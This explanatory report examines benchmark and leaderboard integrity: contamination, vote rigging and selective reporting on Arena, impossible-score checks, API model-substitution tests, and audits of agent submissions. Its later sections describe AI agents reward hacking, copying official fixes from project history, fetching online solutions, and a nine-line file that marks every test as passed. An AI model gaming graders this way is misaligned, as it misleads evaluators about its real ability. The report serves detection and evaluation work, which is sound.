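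### How much does exposure raise a score?

Even when a marker proves that a model saw a test, it doesn't show how much this raised the score. A model that would have got 95% without seeing the questions can gain at most 5 points, while a weaker model could gain far more. Zhang and colleagues found that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop noticeably from GSM8K to GSM1k. They think it unlikely that the company kept GSM8K out of the training data for just that model. Mistral Large may also have seen the problems but been good enough to solve new ones equally well.

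In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the effect of exposure in an experiment with 2,048 new programming tasks, half in SQL and half in Python. Each task had four possible values, and only a private list showed which was correct, so a model without access to the list could do no better than guess. For each model and language, Singh trained two adapters (small sets of extra weights), each on the answers to a different half of that language's tasks. Every task then had one adapter that had seen its answer and one that hadn't, so differences in difficulty could not explain the result.

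Exposure to the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. The models still got most of the tasks wrong, even after training on each answer 64 times. If a contamination test had shown only that the models had seen all the answers, a reader might have assumed a much larger effect.

The gain was almost the same when Singh reworded the tasks, at 3.2 to 10.3 points. It was still 2.8 to 5.6 points when the tasks had a different structure but the same answer. This agrees with the ConStat trials, in which rewording the questions did not always expose an inflated score.

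The size of these gains doesn't show how much contamination inflates scores on real benchmarks. Singh ran the adapters at 28–44% of full strength, and a stronger setting might have produced larger gains. Ability also didn't help on these tasks, whereas a model can often solve a real benchmark question without having seen the answer.

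## Can rigged votes and selective entries be detected on preference leaderboards?

Visitors to a preference leaderboard write their own questions and vote on the answers, so a model has no fixed questions to memorise. But some voters may be dishonest, and developers may enter many models and publish only the best result. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the best-known example, Chatbot Arena, in 2023. It has since become a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. Its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*.

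A visitor can vote for either of the two unnamed models, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that the site chooses which two models appear, so nobody can simply select a favourite and vote for it.

### From votes to ratings

A raw win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that the site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two ratings into a probability of winning. On the leaderboard's scale, the formula is

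P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two models' ratings. Equal ratings give each model a 50% chance, and a lead of 100 points gives the stronger one 64%. The site's software looks for the set of ratings that makes all the recorded votes most probable.

With only two models and no ties, the gap between their ratings is 400 × log10(A's wins / B's wins). If A wins 600 of 1,000 battles, it leads by about 70 points. If someone then adds 100 dishonest votes for B, the lead falls to about 32.

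The formula also compares models that have never been paired in a vote. If A is 70 points above B, and B is 50 above C, then A is 120 above C. A vote between B and C can therefore change A's position relative to either of them.

### How many votes does it take to move a model?

In late 2024 and 2025, three teams estimated how easily dishonest votes could change the ranking. They used copies of past votes, except in one small live trial.

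*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) analyses 55,000 votes on 64 models. Three models were chosen for testing, and each rose four to nine places when 10% of votes came from someone promoting it. When 10% of votes were instead cast carelessly, at random, one of the three rose five places and another fell five. In a trial on 13 October 2024, the team's program sent 100 prompts to the real site and got past its bot checks. The program voted only for ties, to avoid favouring any model.

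To promote a model, someone rigging votes first has to recognise its answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that a simple program could identify most models from the wording of their answers with over 95% accuracy. In its simulation, based on 1.7 million past votes, lifting the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes, and lifting the last of 129 models by four places took 381. The paper's text gives a figure of under 1,000 votes for moving up one place, but its results include a move from fourth to third that took 1,236.

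Those votes would leave much more evidence. The target appears in fewer than one battle in 60, so the 3,127 votes would require about 206,000 prompts, nearly all of which would end without a vote. An operator can see those prompts and limit how many each account may send.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that rigging is more efficient when the rigger also votes in battles between other models, not just those that include the target model. With 20,000 dishonest votes, this method raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with four for voting only in the target's own battles. This was a best case for the rigger, who knew every model's name.

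When two models are nearly tied, far fewer votes are enough to change their order. *Dropping Just a Handful* (Huang et al., 2026) found that removing 0.003% of votes could change which model came first. That was two votes out of 57,477, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. No test could reliably pick out two rigged votes among that many. But if two votes decide first place, the data don't show which model is better, and a careful reader would treat the top two as tied.

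### Three ways to catch a rigger

The published defences look for repeated votes, for voters who differ from the crowd, or for individual votes that contradict past results.

| Defence | What it caught | Honest voting it would affect |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend voters who repeat the same choice 100 times (Min and colleagues) | Removed 80% of the rank gain from riggers who abstain whenever the target is absent | Not measured |
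| Compare each voter with past voters (Chiang and colleagues) | 13 of 25 abnormal users | 1 of 25 normal users |
| Discard votes for a model whose opponent had over a 70% chance of winning (Min and colleagues) | Cut the most efficient rigger's gain from about ten places to six | Up to 30% of honest votes in the battles it covers |

The last entry in the table follows from the rule itself, since Min and colleagues don't report false alarms for any of their defences.

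The repetition rule counts abstentions as repeated choices, so it catches a rigger who skips dozens of battles while waiting for the target model. However, someone who uses the site as a free chatbot and rarely votes leaves the same record. Riggers can also avoid the rule by varying their choices in battles that don't include the target.

Chiang and colleagues give each vote a p-value, roughly the share of past voters who made the same choice between the same two models. They then use Fisher's method, as Cong and colleagues did for crypto exchanges, to combine a user's p-values into a total, M. The test flags the user if M is too large at any of five randomly chosen points in their first 100 votes.

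The paper reports a true positive rate of 90%, but this figure appears to be mislabelled. In its table, 13 of the 14 flagged users were abnormal, which is 93%, but the test caught only 13 of the 25 abnormal users, a true positive rate of 52%. The false-positive rate was 4%, though with only 25 normal users the true rate could be as high as about 20%. The team had also chosen the abnormal users for their repetitive or meaningless prompts, such as typing "hi" 100 times, so the results are weak evidence of how well the test would catch a rigger who used sensible prompts.

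The misses may be partly because the formula, as printed, measures surprise in only one direction. A vote for whichever model comes first in the site's numbering always gets a p-value of 1, however unpopular the choice.

A second test, from *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation*, calculates how likely an ordinary voter would be to cast a user's whole series of votes. It flags the least likely 1% of series, so it wrongly flags 1% of honest voters if they vote as the test assumes. In simulation, it detected riggers who voted at random in battles without their target model, but not those who followed the public ranking in such battles, because their votes looked ordinary.

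The paper proposes adding small errors to the published ratings. A rigger who copies the ratings also copies the errors, which honest voters would not do. Larger errors made riggers easier to catch but also made the ranking less accurate.

All these comparisons need many votes from the same person. Chiang and colleagues describe a dataset in which about 90,000 users cast about 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. A rigger with a thousand accounts could cast 3,000 votes without any account standing out. The operator would then have to look for links between accounts, such as the lockstep behaviour that exposes sellers of GitHub stars.

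The third defence avoids this problem by judging votes instead of voters, but it discards many honest votes. If A beats B in 75% of honest battles, the 70% rule removes every vote for B, a quarter of the honest votes, and A then appears to win every time. If A's early rating was too high by luck, the rule discards the votes that would have corrected it.

### Why honest minorities look like riggers

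Comparing voters with the crowd can flag honest people with minority tastes, because it treats each person's votes as independent draws from everyone's opinions, when people's tastes are in fact consistent. Suppose 90% of visitors prefer long, friendly answers and 10% prefer short, dry ones. Someone from the minority sees four pairs in which one model is friendly and the other is dry, and chooses the dry one each time. If each vote has a p-value of 0.1, M is 18.4, just over the limit of 18.2 that Chiang and colleagues' stricter setting implies for four votes. If the votes were independent draws, this pattern would occur 1 time in 10,000, but one visitor in ten would vote this way.

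Even careful judges often disagree. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to check a sample of battles. The two experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90% of cases, depending on the models, and with the original voters in 73% to 83%. Zhao and colleagues had four motivated students rate answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. Their agreement never exceeded about 27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is complete agreement. Filtering out voters who disagree with others would remove many honest voters on questions like these, and someone rigging votes can choose such questions to avoid detection.

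Past votes may also be a poor baseline for judging new ones. If people have become harder to please, as the title of *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* suggests, an honest voter today could look unusual compared with voters from 2024.

### Has anyone rigged the real leaderboard?

There seems to be no documented vote-rigging campaign. The operator said in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* that, as of early 2025, it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. But its test misses half of the abnormal users, so it could easily miss a careful campaign too. At least one person has claimed online to have rigged votes to win bets, but no published vote records appear to confirm or refute the claim.

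The site already had bot protection, limits on use and a check for malicious users when the researchers reported the weakness in August 2024. It was adding logins and more bot checks by the time they published. The simulated vote counts therefore don't show how hard rigging would be today.

Prediction markets have since added to the motive for rigging votes. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* describes a Polymarket bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026, settled by Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern Time on 31 December. Someone with no connection to any AI company could profit from a few well-timed votes, and the operator might find them only after the market had paid out. Castle sells protection against bots, so it benefits from such worries, and it reports no attack on Arena.

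### The best of many genuine scores

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names, so they can try several variants before deciding which one to release. This can improve their position on the leaderboard without any dishonest votes.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined this practice using records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 to identify models hidden behind code names. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Including Arena's separate image leaderboard, Meta had 43. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

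Even if all the variants are equally good, choosing the highest score produces an inflated figure. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so it differs from the true rating by a random error. The standard error, s, is the typical size of that error. A single variant has about a 7% chance of scoring more than 1.5 standard errors above its true rating. With ten variants, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%. The average result is

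expected best score = true rating + c × s

where c depends on the number of variants and is 1.54 for ten, assuming that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve.

| Variants tested | c | Expected inflation if s is 10 points | If s is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 11 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped, so the gap was only statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer can exploit that noise by publishing the higher score. With errors of this size, choosing the higher-scoring of two identical copies would add about 6 points on average.

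The two sides also disagreed about how much selection raises scores. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objected that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

Arena's figure matches the bottom right of the table, so equally good variants could plausibly produce it. A 50-point gain from twenty variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, much more than random error would produce at that number of votes. The larger gains therefore require variants that really differ in how much voters like them. Singh and colleagues' second experiment shows that this can happen. Two versions of another Cohere model, both candidates for release, scored 1,097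 and 1,059, although part of that gap may also be luck.

Choosing between different variants is less clearly a distortion. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and a variant that voters genuinely prefer deserves its higher rating. But a developer who can test 27 variants has more chances to find one that suits Arena's voters than a developer who tests one, and the chosen variant may be no better at anything else.

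Access to private testing was also in dispute. Singh and colleagues concluded that only some companies knew they could test many variants, and found no private models from academic laboratories. Arena said that any developer could test many variants if Arena had capacity, that this policy had been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025.

In its first response, Arena emphasised that it published a score only for the model a company released. The software developer Simon Willison objected that this missed the main point, because if companies can test dozens of models and quietly drop all but the one they release, they have an incentive to game the leaderboard.

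### The dispute over Llama 4

Shortly before Singh and colleagues published, Meta entered Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which ranked second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta had labelled the model experimental, but many people assumed it was the version they could download. They then found that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the Arena entry.

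The leaderboard's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that the model it entered was customised and optimised for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The operator publicly released over 2,000 battle results, added the downloadable version of the model to the site and said it was updating its policies.

There is no sign that anyone rigged the votes. Visitors apparently preferred the experimental model's answers, and its score may have measured that preference accurately, but readers applied the score to a different model. A check for unusual voters would have found nothing, but giving both versions the same prompts quickly exposed the difference.

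### What would reveal selection?

Analyzing votes can't detect selective reporting because the votes are genuine. Ordinary visitors vote on each variant, and the winner's record looks like that of any model that did well. The evidence is in the scores that the developer chose not to publish.

Releasing only the highest-scoring of several variants should still be faintly detectable after release. The selected score probably benefited from luck, so it tends to fall as new people vote, while an unselected score is as likely to rise as to fall. If each score has a standard error of 10 points before and after release, the best of ten equal variants should drop by about 15 points on fresh votes. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 14 points, so a 15-point drop in one model could easily be chance. An average drop of 15 points across 20 models would be strong evidence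 of selection, because its standard error would be only about 3 points. An outsider running this test would need separate scores for the votes before and after release, and would have to allow for changes in the voters and the competing models.

Fresh votes also reduce the inflation. If a model has 3,000 private votes that overrate it by 15 points and then receives 3,000 accurate ones, the combined score is about 7.5 points too high. Excluding the private votes would remove the inflation. In its 2025 reply, Arena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel.

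The newer policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), marks any score from private testing as preliminary until "enough" fresh votes arrive, but doesn't specify a number. To address the Llama 4 problem, it also requires written confirmation from developers who want a score at launch for a model that is publicly available only on Arena. They must confirm that they will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Arena has published its ranking code, releases some of its votes and has kept a log of changes to its methods since July 2025.

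Developers may still test several variants, and Arena still shares the results with them privately. Singh and colleagues had recommended permanently publishing every score, including those of private variants, and setting a public limit, such as three, on how many variants a developer can test at once. Disclosing just the number of variants tested for each published score would help, because readers could use it with the margin of error to estimate the largest boost that luck alone was likely to give. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* gives only site-wide totals of more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

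## Can a false benchmark submission be recognised?

Developers often run a benchmark themselves and submit the result. They could make up the score, attribute it to the wrong model or give their agent the answers. They could also submit an honest run in which the agent found an unintended shortcut. The easiest check requires only the published score, while the most demanding ones require a full record of what the agent did.

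### Scores that cannot exist

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, has 500 tasks that a model either passes or fails, so the score of a single run must be a multiple of 0.2%. A single run can score 72.4% (362 passes) or 72.6% (363 passes), but not 72.5%, which would require 362.5 passes.

Psychologists know this check as the GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which Nick Brown and James Heathers devised to find impossible averages in published papers. If 25 people rate a film in whole numbers, their average must be a multiple of 0.04, so 3.47 is impossible. In general, a reported mean m of N whole numbers is possible only if some whole number k satisfies

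|m − k/N| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest error that rounding could cause.

A genuine score can correspond to a fractional number of tasks if it is averaged over several runs. In its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Poolside reports that its model Laguna XS.2 scored 69.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which would be 349.5 of the 500 tasks. But Poolside ran the benchmark four times and reported the mean, and 1,398 passes in 2,000 attempts is exactly 69.9%. A reader who overlooked the four runs could wrongly conclude that the score was fabricated. Leaving out tasks can have the same effect. If 23 of the 500 tasks don't work on a developer's servers, 346 passes out of the remaining 477 round to 72.5%, a score that no whole number of passes out of 500 would give.

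The test's power depends on the number of tasks and runs. If someone invents a score to one decimal place for a single run of 500 tasks, there is about a 50% chance that the score is impossible. For a single run of 89 tasks, the size of the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, about 91% of such scores are impossible. For two runs of 500 tasks, every score to one decimal place is possible, so the test can't detect a fake. It also can't detect a score calculated from an invented number of passes.

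Several scores from the same test are harder to invent than one, because they must agree with one another. Suppose a program is tested on 500 scans, 100 of which show a tumour. The paper reports that it found 80% of the tumours and correctly cleared 90% of the healthy scans. The program must then have been right about 80 + 360 = 440 scans, or 88%. If the paper reports an accuracy of 91%, at least one of its numbers is wrong.

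Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, extended this reasoning to 20 common scores. For a test with p positive and n negative cases, their method searches for two whole numbers: tp, the positives that the program got right, and tn, the negatives that it got right. These must satisfy

|f(tp, tn, p, n) − v| ≤ ε

for every reported score v, where f is that score's formula. If no pair works, the scores and the description of the test can't both be correct.

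Many papers instead split their data into parts, test on each part in turn and average the results. Checking every combination is impractical because even five parts with about ten positives and ten negatives each allow roughly ten billion combinations. For four of the scores, Fazekas and Kovács use integer programming, a standard method for finding whole numbers that satisfy constraints. In an example with 1,503 cases in five parts, an accuracy of 82.9% is consistent with the other reported scores, but 82.8% is not.

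They describe these tests as free of false positives because they involve no chance. This is true of the arithmetic, but an inconsistency can still come from an investigator's wrong assumption about the experiment or from a misprint. Their own paper appears to contain a misprint. In an example with 1,000 positives and 6,000 negatives, they list an accuracy of 0.6801 and two other scores, and say that two pairs of counts fit all three. Those pairs give accuracies of 0.6820 and 0.6821, and no pair fits the scores as printed. The most likely explanation is a single wrong digit.

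The two had earlier applied the approach to real research, checking more than 100 papers on programs that trace blood vessels in retinal images. They concluded that most of the studies ranked programs using figures that weren't directly comparable, even though the researchers had tested on the same images. The cause looks more like inconsistent methods than fabrication.

### Does the API serve the claimed model?

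A plausible score may come from a different model than the one named. Outsiders often test a model through an API, and the company that runs the API may answer with a cheaper model without disclosing it.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for models whose weights are public. The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several replies from each and calculates

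D = S(copy, copy) + S(API, API) − 2 × S(copy, API)

Each S is the average similarity between two replies to the same prompt, measured by the number of positions at which both have the same character. Suppose two replies from the copy match in 12 positions on average, and so do two from the API, but a reply from the copy and one from the API match in only 9. D is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both were the same model, D would be close to zero. To find out how large D can get by chance, the tester repeats the calculation with both sets of replies from the trusted copy.

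With a false-positive rate of 5% and about ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect quantization (storing a model's weights less precisely to save money) and watermarking. It detected every swap between models from different families, but only about three quarters of the swaps between some closely related Llama models.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 APIs from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, far more than the false-positive rate of about 1% could explain. All of Perplexity's APIs failed the test, and all of Together AI's passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI.

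A failed test doesn't show that a company swapped the model, because quantization, a watermark or a mistake in the settings could also change the replies. The false-positive rate applies only to a company that runs the published weights with the same settings as the tester. Many honest companies don't, because they add their own system prompts or penalize repetition.

TokenRhythm Technologies (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tried to allow for such differences. Its test measures how surprising each reply is to the claimed model:

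z = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An unusual setting tends to shift the z scores of all replies, while a substitute model produces individual replies that stand out. The test therefore first adjusts the assumed temperature, which controls how random the replies are, until the z scores average about zero. It then counts the replies with a z score above 3 and compares this count with the counts for the genuine model under 16 to 19 different configurations.

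The company evaluated the test on 26 APIs that it considered honest. It also simulated dishonest ones that answered 10% of requests with a similar but different model. These are the results for 200 requests:

| Claimed model and type of request | Highest false-positive rate for any honest API | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short replies with fixed settings | 3.5% | 33% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, ordinary use | 0.2% | 69% |
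| Gemma-4-31B, short replies with fixed settings | 0.3% | 89% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ordinary use | 6.9% | 100% |

The test's power also depended on who hosted the substitute model. The 69% detection rate is for an older Qwen model hosted by an outside provider. With the same model hosted on its developer's own platform, the test never detected the substitution when it affected 10% of requests, and detected it only 7% of the time when it affected 25%.

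TokenRhythm reports that older tests, including an adapted version of Gao and colleagues', had no power in the short-reply trials once it set their thresholds to tolerate the same honest variation. TokenRhythm made the adaptations itself, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. It chose the 26 honest APIs based on their documentation and a brief check of their settings. It analysed ten others separately because they used heavy quantization, added their own instructions or ignored the requested temperature. Some of those providers may be open about these practices, so the false-positive rate among all honest providers could be higher.

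Other audits define honesty even more narrowly. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) counts a false positive only when the test rejects an API that runs the claimed model in the reference configuration. Its false positive rate therefore doesn't cover honest companies that use different settings.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could also spot unusual test prompts and send only those to the real model. Its method needs just one API reply per prompt, which should make the audit easier to disguise. According to *DiFR* (2025), the tester also generates about 100 replies with a local copy of the model and checks how the API's reply ranks among them. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely.

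### Researchers who test the wrong model by mistake

Model substitution can also make an honest researcher's results false. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs". These unofficial services resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers.

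Researchers tested 24 model offerings from three of the services with LLMmap, a tool that identifies a model by comparing its replies to chosen prompts with those of known models. Eleven failed this identity check, and three more differed substantially from the official versions.

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions correctly on a medical exam through Google's own API, but about 37% through the shadow APIs. A researcher who published the lower figure as Gemini's score might be reporting a genuine result from a different model. Zhang and colleagues note that a match with another model supports the suspicion of a swap but doesn't prove it or show that the seller intended to deceive anyone.

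### The Reflection 70B dispute

A well-known dispute over a model's identity began in September 2024, when the head of the startup HyperWrite announced Reflection 70B, a modified version of Llama 3.1 70B, as the world's best open model. Outside testers couldn't reproduce its scores with the downloadable weights. HyperWrite's head blamed a faulty upload and gave some testers access to a private API, where the model did better. Users then reported signs that a hosted version was really Anthropic's Claude. The developer who had trained and hosted the model denied this, and later published a review in which he attributed some of the inflated scores to a bug in the evaluation code.

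Gao and colleagues published their test the following month. It could have shown whether the private API and the downloadable weights produced the same kind of text. If they didn't, comparing the API's text with Claude's replies would have tested the users' accusation directly. Neither comparison could have revealed the evaluation bug, because the bug would inflate any model's score, including the right one's. Finding it required the evaluation code and the model's recorded answers.

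### When the submitter changes the test

Terminal-Bench tests AI agents on command-line tasks, and its maintainers have published several cases of submissions that broke the rules. *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes the first, in which OpenBlock Labs submitted a score that seemed to put its agent, OB-1, in first place. The company had given the agent 30 minutes for every task, although most had a limit of five. This lengthened the limit for 75 tasks and shortened it for three. The maintainers believed it was an honest mistake, and OB-1 returned to first place after OpenBlock resubmitted with the correct limits.

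A later integrity update from Terminal-Bench describes more serious cases:

| Agent | What happened | Explanation or response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OB-1 | OpenBlock stored encrypted solutions inside the agent program | It apologised publicly | Removed from the leaderboard |
| Pilot | QuantFlow uploaded the folder of tests for each task along with the agent | It said this was an accident caused by reusing code from its own testing system | Removed, but invited to resubmit |
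| ForgeCode | The agent wrote itself an instruction file and sometimes included a solution downloaded from the internet | None reported | Affected attempts rescored to zero |

The update defines cheating as a submitter altering the benchmark to gain an advantage or giving the agent information about specific tasks. It defines "reward hacking" as a model exploiting a loophole to pass a task without showing the intended skill. ForgeCode's case is hard to classify because the company built the program that starts by writing an instruction file, but the agent apparently fetched the solutions during the run. The update lists the case under cheating, but the maintainers applied the penalty for reward hacking.

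Under the new rules, submitters must provide a trajectory for every passing attempt. An AI judge reads every trajectory, and submitters can challenge its findings. An attempt that involves reward hacking scores zero, while cheating gets the whole submission removed immediately. Automatic checks also look for altered settings, which should catch a changed time limit.

Trajectories would expose an agent that downloads a solution, since the download is one of its recorded actions. They are less useful against solutions hidden in the agent program, because the record might show only that the agent typed the right commands. An agent that solves a difficult task without looking at any files first would be suspicious, but a submitter could program it to open some files. A better test would be to change a detail of the task, such as the required output, and see whether the agent still gives the old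 answer.

### When the model takes a shortcut

A developer can also submit an inflated score without changing anything. SWE-bench gives an agent a copy of a real software project with a problem that its maintainers later fixed. If the copy includes the project's later history, the agent can find the official fix with one or two commands. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that IQuest-Coder-V1, a model with a claimed score of 81.4%, got roughly a quarter of its correct answers this way. Without those answers its score would be about 61%, although it might have solved some of those tasks without access to the fix. Checking whether the score matched a whole number of tasks would not have revealed the problem, since 81.4% of 500 tasks is exactly 407.

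Wang and colleagues also built BenchJack, an AI system that searches benchmarks for such weaknesses before anyone exploits them. It got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. On SWE-bench, for example, it only had to add a nine-line file that changes every test result to a pass. Determining whether a particular model exploited such a weakness still requires examining that model's trajectories.

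### Scale AI's audit of 3,810 passes

Luo and colleagues at the data company Scale AI examined 3,810 passing attempts from five agent benchmarks. They separated violations, in which the agent knowingly exploited a weakness that affected its grade, from other unearned passes.

Each attempt went through several steps:

1. A program looked for warning signs, such as commands that read the project's history, visits to outside websites or access to grading files. If an agent had read the history, the program compared what it saw with what it submitted.
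2. A language model read the trajectory and labelled the pass legitimate, unearned or a violation. It did this for every attempt, whether or not the program had found anything.
3. Another language model argued against the label. If the first judge had called a pass legitimate, this one looked for a violation without seeing the first verdict. If the first judge had called it unearned, this one saw the reasoning and tested whether the evidence supported it.
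4. If the two disagreed, a different model made the final decision. Disagreement changed the outcome in 7.9% of cases.

In one violation, an agent listed a file's history, found the commit that had solved the same task and displayed the finished code. Its submission then used 78% of the same variable and function names, with only cosmetic changes. In another case, the task had revealed the first six characters of the correct answer, and the agent invented a constant that produced an answer starting with those characters.

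By contrast, an agent that put its tests in a new file instead of the required one got a pass it hadn't earned, but this was not counted as a violation. The tests worked, and nothing suggested that the agent had chosen the wrong file to fool the grader.

The most striking results came from SWEBench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench:

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation | Rate | 95% margin of error |
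|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% | 15–38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% | 60–84% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% | 4–25% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 | 2% | 1–7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% | 59–76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% | 0–4% |

Counting only legitimate passes reverses the ranking of two Claude models. Fable 5 passed 52 of the 70 tasks that Luo and colleagues gave to the Claude models, while the newer Fable 5.1 passed only 36. But 39 of Fable 5's passes involved a violation, compared with four of Fable 5.1's, which leaves 13 legitimate passes for Fable 5 and 32 for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 might have solved more tasks legitimately if it had not found the shortcut, so 13 is a minimum estimate of how many it could solve.

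Luo and colleagues warn against treating the rates as fixed traits of the models. They used existing records in which models had varying access to the internet and project history, and they didn't adjust for these differences. They don't attribute the improvement in the newest models to better alignment, because a change of setup may have removed the opportunity to cheat.

A model that stops exploiting a task may also fail it, which removes the task from the comparison. Fable 5.1 failed 13 of the tasks that Fable 5 had passed, and Fable 5 had committed violations on 12 of them. This explains only a little of the drop in the violation rate, because on the 36 tasks that both models passed, the rate was still 67% for Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1.

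Opus 4.7 also had three attempts at each task, while Fable 5 had one. Luo and colleagues counted a violation if any passing attempt contained one, so Opus 4.7 had more chances for a violation to be counted. With equal attempts, the rise in violations from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 might have been larger.

The rates were far lower on some other benchmarks. On MCP Atlas, which tests how agents use outside tools, no model had a violation on more than 4% of the tasks compared. Luo and colleagues also cite an audit by Cursor, a coding-tool maker, of 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 Max. Without knowing which attempts had passed, the auditor found that the agent had looked up the project's published code in 57% of attempts and searched the project's history in 9%.

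### How accurate are the judges?

The two people who labelled 39 attempts by hand to check the judges were members of Scale AI's own team. They agreed on whether a pass was legitimate in 34 cases, or 87%. This sounds good, but two people who both call nearly everything legitimate would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

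Here kappa was only 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. This implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 83% of cases, because most attempts fell into the same category. The other category had too few attempts to show whether people reliably recognise an unearned pass. Kappa was higher, at 0.54, when the two people also distinguished violations from other unearned passes. In every disagreement, the same person judged more harshly.

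The AI judges matched all 31 cases where the two people agreed on the exact label. If the judges' true error rate were 9%, they would still match all 31 about one time in 20, so the result doesn't rule out an error rate near 10%.

A 9% error rate could not explain violations in 36 of Fable 5's 49 tasks, but it matters much more for Fable 5.1. The judges flagged four of that model's 36 passes. If they wrongly flagged 9% of honest passes, they would flag about three of the 36 even if all were legitimate.

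The audit's results suggest that false accusations are rarer than that. The judges found no violations in GPT-6 Astra's 96 passes on SWEBench Pro. If they had wrongly accused 3% of those passes, they would have had only about a 5% chance of flagging none. They also found none in Opus 4.8's 295 passes on MCP Atlas. Their false-positive rate may differ for other models and benchmarks, but it was evidently low in these two groups. These results don't show how many real violations the judges missed. Researchers could measure that by planting known shortcuts in the tasks and counting how many of the resulting violations the judges find.

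Other teams have made judging by language models more reliable by checking the results by hand. For *OWE-Bench*, a set of 26 long engineering tasks, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) had language models read all 2,912 runs by 14 AI models. A person then checked every violation included in the count. The team found attempts to exploit the test in 38 runs (1.3%). Only eight of these had earned any credit, and setting their scores to zero didn't change any model's rank. The manual check reduces false accusations, but it can't recover violations that the language models missed.

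The benchmark's design probably helps explain the low rate. OWE-Bench grades the finished work in a separate environment with its own copy of the checking code, so agents that tampered with the grader gained nothing. Poolside likewise removed the leaked project history from four agent benchmarks before using them to measure its Laguna models. Poolside's own judge and a manual review then found no significant reward hacking.

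### Repairing the test and running it again

Blocking a known shortcut may not be enough. On one SWEBench Pro task, Luo and colleagues' first repair stopped the recorded command from revealing protected material but left a readable copy of a hidden test elsewhere, which one of seven new attempts found. After they removed the copy, none of the new attempts reached the protected material and one passed legitimately. They therefore recommend both replaying the old exploit and running agents on the repaired task again. They demonstrated this on only three tasks, so other shortcuts could remain even after a repair passes both checks.

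Trajectory audits usually use trajectories supplied by the submitter. A dishonest developer could delete the step in which the agent read the answer, or invent a convincing record of work that never happened. Maintainers can avoid relying on these records by rerunning the agent on their own computers, preferably with some tasks the developer has never seen.

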